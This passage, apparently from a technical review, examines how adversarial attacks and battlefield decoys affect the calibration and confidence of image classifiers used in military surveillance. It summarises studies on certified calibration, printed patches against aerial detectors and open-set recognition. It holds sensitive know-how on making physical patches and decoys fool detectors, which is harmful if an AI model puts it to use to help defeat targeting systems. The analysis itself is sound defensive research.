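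This is the most direct attempt to lower a network's confidence in its errors, but a calibration test on clean images would hardly show the benefit. In such a test by Qin and colleagues, networks trained this way had an ECE of 2.37% on CIFAR-10, close to the 2.49% of ordinary networks, and 7.95% on CIFAR-100, worse than the ordinary 6.11%. An enemy who only wants to overload the analysts could also exploit the method, because the network has learned to respond to small changes with low confidence.

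### Whether a benign score would pick the safer model

A buyer who knows only each of two networks' ECE on unattacked images would choose the network with the lower one. The results from Emde and colleagues can be used to test that choice, because they also ran their attacks, which change a network's confidence but not its label, on adversarially trained networks. They limited the changes to the images to 2/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

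| Data and attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no attack | 3.70% | 9.03% |
| ImageNet, lower confidence in true label | 47.23% | 11.62% |
| ImageNet, lower confidence in predicted label | 25.17% | 13.54% |
| ImageNet, raise confidence in predicted label | 23.72% | 0.91% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 3.06% | 20.69% |
| CIFAR-10, lower confidence in true label | 18.79% | 23.51% |
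| CIFAR-10, lower confidence in predicted label | 11.87% | 25.59% |
| CIFAR-10, raise confidence in predicted label | 5.19% | 11.92% |

On ImageNet, the ordinary network's calibration error is more than 5 points lower on benign images, but about three and a half times the other network's under the most damaging attack. Choosing between them by their benign scores would therefore favor the wrong one. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network is better calibrated on benign images and under every attack in the table, so the same method would favor the right one by this measure.

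The measure is a poor guide to confident errors because it penalises underconfidence as much as overconfidence. Raising confidence in the predicted label brought the adversarially trained network closer to calibration on both datasets, which suggests it had been underconfident. A buyer worried about wrong labels passing a confidence threshold of 0.8 might prefer that network even on CIFAR-10. The network would probably compare better still under attacks that change the label, since it was trained to resist them.

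Ledda and colleagues tested eight ImageNet networks. Four had signed errors between −0.01 and 0.11 on clean pictures, but the attack that raises confidence lowered these to between −0.12 and −0.28, which is serious overconfidence. The other four started with larger errors, between 0.16 and 0.19, and ended between 0.01 and 0.07. Anyone who chose the network with the smallest error on clean pictures would have picked the one that became most overconfident under attack.

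Part of the explanation is arithmetic, since an underconfident network's confidence can rise for a while before it exceeds its accuracy. An engineer could make any network underconfident by raising its temperature. But the attack also shifted the signed error of the second four networks less, by 0.09 to 0.18, compared with 0.23 to 0.27 for the first four. The second four were also more accurate on clean pictures, at 76% to 79% against 53% to 64%, so their calibration on those pictures may have had little to do with their resistance. The CIFAR-10 networks showed no such reversal. The same attack brought 14 of the 15 closer to calibration, because most had been so underconfident.

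Ledda and colleagues also tested six CIFAR-10 networks on pictures from ten classes that the networks had no labels for, which is closer to the problem of decoys. They measured how often an unfamiliar picture produced more uncertainty than a familiar one. Without an attack, this happened 82% to 84% of the time. An attack of up to 8 colour steps that lowered uncertainty about the unfamiliar pictures reduced the rate to between 64% and 68% for five of the networks. The sixth, which had the highest rate before the attack, fell to 35%, well below the 50% expected by chance.

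### Certified calibration

Every test so far depends on the attacks that researchers thought to try. With certification, researchers instead look for a limit on the damage that any attack below a stated size can do. Emde and colleagues extend certification from single predictions to the calibration of a whole test set.

Emde and colleagues start with randomised smoothing, a method that runs the network on many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and combines the answers. A small change to the picture can alter the combined answer only slightly, because the noisy copies of the original and changed pictures overlap heavily. This makes it possible to calculate a radius $R$ within which the label cannot change. The size of a change is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the picture's colour values. In their main tests, they used 100,000 noisy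 copies per picture. Sampling leaves a small chance of error, which they set at 0.1% for each picture.

The next step is a bound on each confidence. If the smoothed network has confidence $z$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the simpler of their two formulas says that an attack within $R$ can move the confidence only to a value between

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(z)-\frac{R}{\sigma}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(z)+\frac{R}{\sigma}\right),$$

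where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. (In practice, $z$ is itself an estimate, which widens the range a little.) With $\sigma=0.5$ and $R=0.25$, a confidence of 0.80 can end up anywhere from 0.63 to 0.91, and a confidence of 0.60 anywhere from 0.40 to 0.77.

The bound on the Brier score follows directly. Since the labels are fixed, the attacker does most damage by pushing every correct prediction to the bottom of its range and every wrong one to the top. If $l_n$ and $u_n$ are the ends of the range for prediction $n$, the worst possible score is

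$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{correct}}(1-l_n)^2+\sum_{\text{wrong}}u_n^2\right].$$

Suppose the prediction at 0.80 is correct and the one at 0.60 is wrong. Their Brier score is 0.20 before an attack and at most about 0.37 afterward.

ECE is harder to bound, because errors in the same bin can cancel. With two bins that meet at 0.5, the same two predictions both begin in the upper bin, where accuracy is 0.5 and average confidence is 0.70, so the ECE is 0.20. Moving them to the values that maximise the Brier score, 0.63 and 0.77, leaves the average confidence at 0.70 and the ECE at 0.20. An attacker could instead move the wrong prediction down to 0.49, into the lower bin. The two errors would then no longer cancel, and the ECE would rise to (0.37 + 0.49)/2, or 0.43.

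Finding the worst case therefore means choosing a bin and a confidence for every prediction at once. Emde and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem and search for the solution numerically. They found larger errors this way than with two simpler methods. Unlike the Brier bound, however, the result is an estimate of the worst case and could be too low, so they call it an approximate certified calibration error.

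The bounds are often too loose to reassure a user. For one smoothed ImageNet network, the approximate bound was 15.81% at a radius of 0.05 and 50.18% at 0.5. These figures exclude every image whose label Emde and colleagues could not certify at that radius, and an attacker may be able to change those labels most easily. Fine-tuning on images altered to worsen calibration cut the best bound on CIFAR-10 at radius 1 from 56.36% to 47.08% among networks of similar certified accuracy, but it improved the ImageNet results by only one or two percentage points.

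The certified results also limit the claim that more robust networks are better calibrated. At small radii, networks with higher certified accuracy tended to have smaller bounds on calibration error, but at large radii the relation reversed. Emde and colleagues suggest that a network gains certified accuracy by widening the gap between its scores for the two most likely classes, which can make it overconfident.

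Even the largest radius in their tests, 3, includes few of the changes an army can make to a scene. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, a change of that size spread evenly would shift each colour value by about two steps. A printed patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of such a picture. If it alters each colour value in that area by half the full range, the total change is about 43, more than 14 times the radius. A camouflage net over a vehicle that fills much of the frame can change far more. For a decoy, there is usually no original picture to measure a change against, because the enemy has put a new object in front of the camera.

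## The view that deception is harder in the field than in the laboratory

Nearly all the attacks described so far alter image files. An enemy in the field has to change the scene instead, using something that still works after printing and from whatever distance and angle the camera has. Some researchers think this is so difficult that published attacks overstate the danger. If they are right, most images a fielded system receives are closer to benign data than the worst cases imply, and a calibration test on benign data applies to more of them.

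If 1% of pictures contain a patch that fools the classifier at 0.95 confidence, those pictures add 0.95 points to the ECE by the formula $d(c-a)$. If only one patch in ten works and the rest change nothing, accuracy on those pictures is about 0.86. They then add less than 0.1 points because there are far fewer errors, though each is just as confident.

### What the attacker has to know

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues ask whether an enemy could hide a valuable object from US military systems that search camera images, radar images and intercepted signals. They conclude that such attacks pose less risk than academic research implies. They assume that the enemy must change physical objects, because an enemy who could alter images inside a military network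 could do more destructive things there.

The enemy may also have to compute the pattern without a copy of the model. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this hinders an attack, using a small network that labelled 73% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The attacker built a substitute model from whatever information was available and used it to compute the attack.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
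|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

These figures give little support to the view that attacks are impractical, because an attacker who knew nothing about the target lost only 10 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the substitute model closely resembled the target because CIFAR-10 pictures are so alike. The attacker could also change every pixel, which no one can do with a printed sheet.

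In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) simulated printed decals and found one case in which a decal was less effective when it was designed without using the target network. Their targets included segmentation networks, which mark the pixels that belong to a vehicle. A roof decal computed on other models made one such network lose 5.8% of the vehicles it had previously found, compared with 12.5% for a decal computed on that network itself under similar settings.

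### A printed patch in the desert

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested printed patches against drone video. The RAND study appears to describe the same trial, because it shares the model of Jeep, the drone photographer and many authors, so the two publications should count as one experiment.

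The Jeep drove around a property in the Californian desert while the drone filmed it, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). Hartnett and colleagues attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. They had full knowledge of the models and computed patches meant to make them detect false objects inside the patch and miss real ones elsewhere.

The patches worked when pasted into image files. One detector, trained on aerial photographs of cars, had a mean average precision of 0.45. This score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a detector finds objects and labels them. A small patch reduced it to 0.19 and a larger one to zero. Random patterns of the same sizes reduced it only to 0.40 and 0.27, respectively.

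Hartnett and colleagues then printed patches, the largest on sheets 4 feet square, and put them on the Jeep or along its route. They could not find any frame in which a patch worked as intended. Zhang and colleagues report a slight effect at lower altitudes. At 100 feet, patches made two of the detectors box the Jeep as two objects instead of one, though they still detected it. The effect disappeared above roughly that height.

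Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches did cause false detections, and so did patches pasted digitally into the desert images. Hartnett and colleagues therefore suspect the problem was scale. Some of the patches came from satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide represented a square 48 metres across. The printed sheet was 1.2 metres across, about a fortieth of that width. In a digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its original size cancelled its effect.

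This mismatch makes the trial weak evidence about what a competent enemy could do. Only one patch was computed to tolerate changes in size, and only between half and double the original, and it did no better than the others. Hartnett and colleagues also tried just one type of attack, and they say they are not claiming that every physical attack would fail.

The scale problem is real, however. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch effective against distant surveillance aircraft would have to be at least the size of a football field. Such a patch would suit only targets that rarely move, and its users would have to repaint it whenever the surveilling side retrained its model.

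Their argument about video is less convincing. They calculate that even if a patch worked in 99% of frames, a detector processing 30 frames a second would still find the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average. They assume that errors in different frames are independent, but neighbouring frames show almost the same patch from almost the same angle, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The vehicle could therefore stay hidden for much longer.

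### How ink, distance and angle weaken a patch

*AdvScene* (2026) lists the changes that a physical patch has to survive, including printing, camera capture, sensor noise and differences in viewpoint, distance and light. Together they can undo most of an attack's effect. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), two detectors averaged 0.96 and 0.98 confidence on objects without patches. Digital patches lowered these averages to 0.55 and 0.77. When the same patches were printed and placed in the scene, the averages fell only to 0.88 and 0.93, less than a quarter of the digital drop in each case.

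Shrestha and colleagues examined several causes separately. They computed 2-metre-square decals for vehicle roofs in a simulated city, then tested them on 2,534 views of three other vehicles from altitudes of 19 to 63 metres.

The first cause is the limited range of inks. Researchers printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found that the average colour strength had fallen by almost half. They then computed one decal from colours the printer could reproduce and another from an evenly spaced set of digital colours. Over three runs, the printable decal was clearly more effective against three of six segmentation networks, but less effective against two of four detectors. A limited ink range therefore need not weaken an attack if the attacker first measures which colours the printer can reproduce and computes the pattern from them.

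Panel size is a stricter limit, because a decal has to fit on one flat surface. Nobody could attach one that stretches across a truck's cab, the gap behind it and the cargo bed.

Altitude then blurs whatever fits. If a patch has $R$ elements along a side of $s$ metres, and each camera pixel covers $g$ metres of ground, the number of patch elements per camera pixel along each side is

$$\rho=\frac{Rg}{s}.$$

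For a decal with 256 elements along a 2-metre side and a camera pixel covering 5.6 centimetres, $\rho$ is about 7, so each pixel averages roughly seven elements in each direction. The decal is only about 36 pixels wide, and doubling the altitude halves its width in pixels. The table gives results for one segmentation network, which Shrestha and colleagues had used to compute the decal, with the camera almost directly above it.

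| Altitude | Vehicles lost because of the decal |
|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 4% |

The decal also succeeded less often as the view moved away from vertical. Across all altitudes, it succeeded in 29% of views within 10 degrees of vertical, 7% of those between 30 and 40 degrees, and none beyond 60 degrees. A flat panel covers fewer pixels when seen from the side, but some of the decline is due to the attack's design, since Shrestha and colleagues computed the decal using only views within 8 degrees of vertical.

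Distance also weakens patches at ground level. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes phone-camera tests of 30 types of patch, in which a detector's average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the distance increased to 9 metres.

An enemy also can't choose the exact picture the camera takes. Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate printable pattern for each of 24 near-vertical views, and all 24 defeated the network. A single decal computed to work on many vehicles and views succeeded in only 10 of the 24 views. An attack that works on one frame is therefore little evidence that a decal would work all day.

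### Comparing a patch with an ordinary object

Putting any large object on a vehicle's roof changes the vehicle's appearance and may confuse a detector. To find out how much the computed pattern adds, Shrestha and colleagues repeated every simulated test with a size-matched control, an ordinary cargo marking of the same dimensions. These are the shares of vehicles that four detectors lost:

| Detector | Computed decal | Ordinary marking | Difference |
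|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 5.1% | 3.4% | 1.7 points |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1.8 points |
| FCOS | 5.3% | 4.9% | 0.4 points |
| YOLOv8n | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.5 points |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) The ordinary marking accounts for about two-fifths of the apparent success against Faster R-CNN and about nine-tenths against FCOS and YOLOv8n. A success rate published without such a control could therefore be due mostly to covering part of the vehicle. However, the ordinary marking had almost no effect on one segmentation network, which lost 0.1% of vehicles with it and 12.7% with the computed decal.

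Shrestha and colleagues also printed the decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them with and without it. They scaled the camera distances to match views of real vehicles from the air. In the 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated altitude range, the decal never made the detector lose the vehicle. With no successes in 21 independent trials, the upper 95% confidence bound on the success rate is

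$$1-0.05^{1/21}=0.133.$$

The simulated decal's success rate was 0.121, below that bound, so the test could not rule out that the printed decal worked equally well. If the true rate were 0.121, about one such test in 15 would produce no successes. The evidence is weaker still because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If the pairs amounted to seven independent trials, the bound would be about 0.35.

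Shrestha and colleagues estimate that a conclusive test would need on the order of 100 pairs. They also warn against applying their bound to full-size vehicles outdoors. The decal succeeded once, in a closer photograph that they excluded because it corresponded to an altitude below the simulated range.

### Patches that worked outdoors

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) obtained much stronger results with real cars. Their printed patches were either sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on car roofs or strips laid on the ground around a car. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They attacked a YOLOv3 detector that they had trained to find cars from above. The table gives the detector's average objectness score with the patch as a fraction of its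 average without it.

| Scene and patch | Objectness relative to normal |
|---|---|
| Side street, on the roof | 0.20 to 0.34 |
| Side street, around the car | 0.43 and 0.75 |
| Car park, on the roof | 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75 |

In one example, strips around a car lowered its objectness score from 0.914 to 0.288. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would no longer report that car, so the result would be a missed detection rather than a confident error.

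The success probably owes much to preparation. Du and colleagues had full knowledge of the detector. They also computed the patches on photographs of the same street and car park, taken from the same heights, with each patch at roughly its real size in the scene. This avoided the scale mismatch that probably spoiled the desert trial. An enemy protecting a fixed site might be able to prepare in a similar way, but the crew of a moving vehicle can seldom know how high the camera will be.

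The outdoor test also had no control using printed random patterns. In digital tests, random patterns on roofs cut objectness by 29% in the side street and 51% in the car park. Outdoors, the computed roof patches cut it by 66% to 80% in the side street, well above the digital result for random patterns. In the car park, though, they cut it by only 25% and 49% for two of the three cars, less than random patterns had in the digital test. For those two cars, the computed pattern may have added nothing to the effect of a large sheet of paper.

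In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) report that the most effective patch placement differed between simulation and the field. In their digital tests, strips around the car worked best, cutting objectness by 86% compared with 73% for a roof patch. Outdoors, roof patches worked better and left objectness in the side street at roughly a fifth to a third of normal. Woo and Lee suggest that this is because a roof patch moves with the car and stays visible, while strips on the ground must be carefully aligned with it. However, their table of outdoor results cites Du and colleagues and gives the same eleven values, so it is not evidence from a second outdoor trial.

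Patches have also worked in tests for self-driving cars, where *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports consistently high success after the patches were printed and placed in real scenes. Evidence on both sides remains thin. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) notes that researchers usually assess real-world effectiveness in a limited and qualitative way.

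### Why this evidence doesn't cover decoys and nets

These trials tested computed patterns, and the difficulties they found mostly don't apply to older methods of deception. Making a dummy tank or a camouflage net requires no knowledge of the enemy's model, so it doesn't matter if the model is secret or changes. Both are made at full size for outdoor use and have no finely computed pattern for altitude to blur. Distance may even help a decoy by hiding the details that distinguish it from a real vehicle. Zhang and colleagues studied only attempts to hide objects and expressly left decoys for future work.

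Combining sensors, a recommended defence, works less well against a good decoy than against a printed patch. A patch designed to fool a camera won't fool a radar, but a decoy can imitate several signatures at once, as the American copies of the Bradley fighting vehicle were meant to do.

Part of the case against adversarial patches is that simpler methods work better. Hartnett and colleagues point out that someone who wants to defeat a stop-sign detector could put a bag over the sign. This is a good reason to worry less about patches, but not about deception in general. An army that gives up on patches because camouflage nets are cheaper will still use the nets, and a calibration test on benign data does not include them.

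The control experiments also show that an object can mislead a model even if nobody has optimized it to do so. In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, the ordinary cargo marking made CLIPSeg, a network that finds objects from a written description, miss about a third of the vehicles it had found before. Zhang and colleagues simulated putting a one-foot metal reflector on each vehicle in a set of radar images. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57% to 32%, although they had not designed the reflector to exploit that model. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors restored the score to 56%. A defender can therefore adapt to simple deception, but needs examples of it first.

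## What decoys do to a classifier's confidence

A network learns to recognise tanks from the features that distinguish them from the other objects in its training pictures, perhaps the turret, the long barrel and the row of wheels. People rely on many of the same features, so anyone who builds a dummy tank to fool people will copy them. If the copy is good, the network computes almost the same logits for the dummy as for a real tank, and softmax converts them into almost the same confidence. The network is still working as trained. It learned to separate tanks from trucks and buses, and a canvas tank looks more like a tank than like either.

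*Army Figures It Can Outsmart the Enemy With Fake Tanks, Plastic Soldiers* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) described canvas decoys based on enlarged photographs of real tanks, jets and trucks. A thin heating film lined the canvas, and designers varied the film's composition to imitate the heat of a vehicle's wheels, engine and armour.

Driver-assistance systems have made the same kind of mistake with projected images. *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) reports that an image of a pedestrian projected onto a road caused Tesla's Autopilot to brake. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) covers a similar trick with projected lane lines and points out that it exploits what the model is meant to do rather than a flaw in it, which is also true of a decoy.

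A classifier's confidence tends to be low when an object only partly resembles a class it has learned. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a whaling ship shown to a classifier that had learned 20 classes of vessel from a database of fighting ships. The top label was "training ship" at 28%, followed by "patrol boat" at 20%, and the ship's harpoon had raised the military score. A crude decoy with one convincing feature might score no higher, and a system with a confidence threshold of 80% would then pass the image to an analyst.

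Chance resemblance is sometimes enough to cause a confident error. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) reports that a standard detector, run on a large collection of ordinary photographs, made errors with confidence above 0.8 in 43,860 of them. It either drew a box that matched no labelled object or gave an object the wrong label. Some of these apparent errors may reflect gaps in the human labelling, but nobody had designed any of the objects to deceive a detector.

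### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier might be highly confident even about a decoy that looks like nothing in its training set. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of network can become more confident as its input moves further from the data it was trained on.

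The theorem concerns networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input. Now take an image, treat it as a list of numbers and multiply them all by a factor $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ grows, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logit for label $k$ has the form $\alpha g_k + a_k$, where $g_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The confidence in the label with the largest $g_k$ is

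$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq k} e^{-\alpha(g_k-g_j)+(a_j-a_k)}},$$

which approaches 1 as $\alpha$ increases. With two labels, equal constants and a difference of 0.5 between the two rates, the confidence is 0.73 at $\alpha=2$ and 0.993 at $\alpha=10$.

This holds for almost any starting input, on the mild condition that no two labels have the same linear part within a region. Temperature scaling only delays the rise in confidence, because it divides the logits by a fixed number. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because the classifier's answers on these inputs have high confidence.

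Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to photographs, because a pixel has a maximum brightness and so $\alpha$ can't grow without limit. They therefore scaled up random noise and then forced the values back into the valid range. Ordinary networks classified at least 98.7% of the resulting images with more than 95% confidence. Strange images can therefore get high confidence even when their pixel values are valid, although scaled noise is very different from anything an army would deploy.

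Their other experiments are closer to the decoy problem. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and recorded its average confidence on images from other sources. They also tried a remedy that fills half of each training batch with noise images. For each noise image, they used an attack to search for a nearby image that gives high confidence, then trained the network to spread its confidence on that image evenly over all labels.

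| Pictures shown to the network | Ordinary training | Training with attacked noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| Other everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.738 | 0.745 |

The remedy worked very well on noise and house numbers but had no effect on CIFAR-100, whose pictures resemble the network's training images. A dummy tank is meant to resemble a real one far more closely than that, so the remedy probably wouldn't help against it either. Hein and colleagues also prove that another kind of network, which classifies an input by its distance from stored training examples, gives almost equal confidence to every label when the input is far from all of them. A good decoy would fool this network too, because it would be close to the stored examples of the real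 object.

### Giving the classifier an "unknown" label

Open-set recognition is the branch of machine learning that deals with objects that fit none of a classifier's labels. Its best-known early method for deep networks is OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015). OpenMax adds an "unknown" label and does not need examples of unknown objects to train the network.

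For each known label, engineers average the logits of the training pictures that belong to it and measure how far those pictures typically lie from the average. They fit a statistical distribution, the Weibull, to the larger distances. When a new picture arrives, OpenMax compares its logits with the average for each of the leading labels and computes a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. The weight is close to 1 if the picture lies within the usual distance and falls towards 0 if it lies well outside. In the notation of *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018), the revised logits for $N$ labels are

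$$\hat{y}_i = y_i w_i \quad (i \le N), \qquad \hat{y}_{N+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i(1-w_i).$$

The system adds any score the known labels lose to the "unknown" label, then applies softmax to all $N+1$ scores. It rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or, as *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) explains, if the highest probability is below a chosen threshold.

In the earlier example, the logits were 4 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for bus. If OpenMax adjusts only the leading label and gives an odd piece of farm machinery a weight of 0.1 for "tank", the tank logit falls to 0.4 and "unknown" gets 3.6. The system rejects the picture, with a probability of 0.76 for "unknown". A good dummy tank with the same logits might get a weight of 0.95. Its tank logit is then 3.8, "unknown" gets 0.2, and the confidence in "tank" is 0.80, compared with 0.84 under plain softmax.

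OpenMax is therefore useful against objects that happen to trigger the wrong label, including meaningless computer-generated "fooling" images. But it measures distance using the network's existing features, and *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) notes that it doesn't improve those features for spotting unknowns. OpenMax won't distinguish steel from canvas if the features don't.

The survey also describes methods that train on examples of unknown or background objects. For decoys, this would mean collecting pictures of dummies and perhaps giving them their own label. This should work on the types in the collection if the camera can resolve some difference between them and real vehicles, but the enemy can then switch to types from another supplier that are not in the collection.

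### How the number of decoys changes the meaning of a score

How misleading a score becomes depends partly on how many decoys there are.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 objects in benign data as tanks, each with confidence 0.9, and 90 of those labels are right. The enemy then adds one decoy for every real tank. If decoys get that score as often as real tanks do, the classifier also labels 90 decoys as tanks, and only 90 of its 190 labels, or 47%, are right. With three decoys per tank, 90 of 370 are right, or 24%, but the classifier's confidence in each label is still 0.9.

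In general, let $n$ be the number of calls at confidence $c$ on benign data, of which $cn$ are right. Let $r$ be the number of decoys per real target, and let a decoy reach that score $l$ times as often as a target does. The decoys add $rlcn$ wrong calls, so the fraction of calls that are right becomes

$$\frac{cn}{n+rlcn}=\frac{c}{1+rlc}.$$

This is the earlier bin formula when every call on a deceptive input is wrong, with the share of deceptive inputs written in terms of $r$ and $l$. The table gives the result for $c=0.9$.

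| Decoys per target ($r$) | $l=1$ | $l=0.5$ | $l=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 47% | 62% | 83% |
| 3 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| 10 | 9% | 16% | 47% |

The effect of decoys depends only on the product $rl$, so an enemy can make up for poor decoys by building more of them. Ten decoys that are each classified as a tank a tenth as often as a real tank is have the same effect as one perfect copy.

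Better performance on benign data barely helps. If calls at 0.99 confidence are right 99% of the time on benign data, adding one perfect decoy per target cuts their accuracy to just under 50%, compared with 47% for calls at 0.9. Accuracy cannot exceed $1/(1+rl)$, whatever the value of $c$. Raising the threshold helps only if it excludes a larger share of decoys than of real targets, so that $l$ falls as $c$ rises.

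The formula also works for all calls above a threshold, with $c$ as the accuracy of those calls. The results from Hein and colleagues give an idea of how much $l$ can vary. After the special training, a threshold that kept 95% of the CIFAR-10 pictures also kept 71% of the CIFAR-100 pictures but only 12% of the house numbers, so $l$ was about 0.75 for the CIFAR-100 pictures and 0.12 for the house numbers. With $c=0.9$ and one unfamiliar picture for each familiar one, accuracy would be 54% in the first case and 81% in the second. Neither figure is an estimate for decoys, because a decoy has to receive one particular label, while the unfamiliar pictures could receive any of the ten.

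On a battlefield, $l$ might even exceed 1, because an army hides its real tanks under nets and among trees but has good reason to leave some decoys where a drone will get a clear view. If a decoy reaches a high score twice as often as a hidden tank ($l = 2$), one decoy per tank cuts the accuracy of calls made at 0.9 confidence to 32%.

An operator who knew $r$ and $l$ could correct the score with the same formula. But the enemy chooses $r$ and can change it from one place to the next. An operator who assumes one perfect decoy per tank will expect 47% of calls at 0.9 to be right. If there are five, only 16% will be. An operator who corrects too far will hold fire on real tanks. According to Finabel, one purpose of decoys is to make the other side question the reliability of its own intelligence.

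### Decoys in Kosovo and Ukraine

Chapple reports in *Tanks But No Tanks* that Yugoslavia used dummy weapons to divert NATO missiles during the 1999 Kosovo war. That was well before armies had modern neural networks to interpret images, so the dummies had to fool people and conventional sensors. Chapple also quotes the head of Inflatech, a Czech manufacturer, as saying that an enemy who fires a $70,000 missile at a $30,000 inflatable tank has lost the exchange economically.

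Prices have since fallen a long way. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) summarises a Telegraph investigation that found inflatable aircraft on sale online for as little as a few hundred dollars. One Chinese manufacturer, Gauss, advertises models that imitate the heat and radio signatures of real equipment. Its catalogue includes inflatable hangars and shelters that have a heat signature to suggest something valuable is inside. Sandboxx's *Inflatable tanks and artillery* cites a social media account that had already described heat packs inside Russian inflatables in early 2023.

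At these prices, $r$ could be large, but nobody outside the armies concerned seems to know how large. Since the full-scale invasion, Russia has imported at least 10 billion roubles' worth of Chinese goods under the customs code that makers of inflatable decoys use. *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) treats imports of about €110 million, apparently the same goods, as purchases of decoys. Militarnyi notes that the code also covers sports and tourism equipment, so the figure is weak evidence of how many dummy tanks Russia has bought. However, The Telegraph found earlier confirmation that Russia uses at least some Chinese decoys.

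The best figure for $r$ comes from drone warfare. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that unarmed decoys make up half of the drone swarms Russia launches at Ukraine, or about one decoy per armed drone. The decoys carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly enough to make a cheap foam or wooden drone look like an armed one. Because these decoys deceive radar, they don't provide a value of $l$ for an image classifier.

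Some decoys have drawn fire. According to Business Insider, a Ukrainian official said Russia wasted Kalibr cruise missiles on wooden copies of the HIMARS rocket launcher. Business Insider also reports that radar reflectors cut from oil barrels attracted attacks. *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* (Udinmwen, 2026) mentions a Russian strike that destroyed a fake Ukrainian F-16.

Each such hit shows that the enemy's chain of sensors, software and people accepted a decoy as a real target, but not whether a classifier took part or what confidence it reported. An analyst may have chosen the target by eye or overruled a low-confidence label. The reports are also a biased sample, because an army has good reason to publicise the missiles its enemy wasted, while decoys that the enemy ignored go unreported. Even a complete list of hits wouldn't be enough to calculate $l$, which also requires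 the number of decoys that the enemy recorded on camera and rejected.

Accounts that mention AI directly are more speculative. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, reports that Russia has placed mannequins in trenches, but only suggests that an AI system could mistake one for a soldier.

Maurin, who served at Pokrovsk and founded the decoy developer Fog Defence, is careful about the same distinction despite having a commercial reason to blur it. He argues that military deception should now target the whole automated chain of sensing and classification as well as the enemy commander. His main example is a human reaction to a fake radio call, which drew two Russian soldiers out of a bunker in January 2025. He calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He expects any advantage to shrink with exposure, because a system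 trained on confirmed examples of a fake will learn to label it. He suggests that, in the meantime, even a decoy the system eventually rejects may use up analysts' attention or computing capacity.

### Scores on replicas

A search found no published confidence scores from image classifiers given images of military decoys. Armies may well have measured such scores and kept the results secret.

The closest published confidence scores are for toy soldiers. *Human Activity Recognition Using Visual Object Detection* (2019) describes a detector trained to recognise standing and lying figures from pictures with no real people in them. On new pictures, it gave 89% confidence to a standing toy soldier, 99% to one lying down, and 99% to a real person lying down. The detector evidently relied on features that toys and people share, as a decoy maker would hope. But at least in its early versions, it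 also produced many false detections on unrelated objects, so its 99% scores are weak evidence of a close match. It also generalised from replicas to a real person, whereas a decoy has to make a military classifier mistake a replica for a real target.

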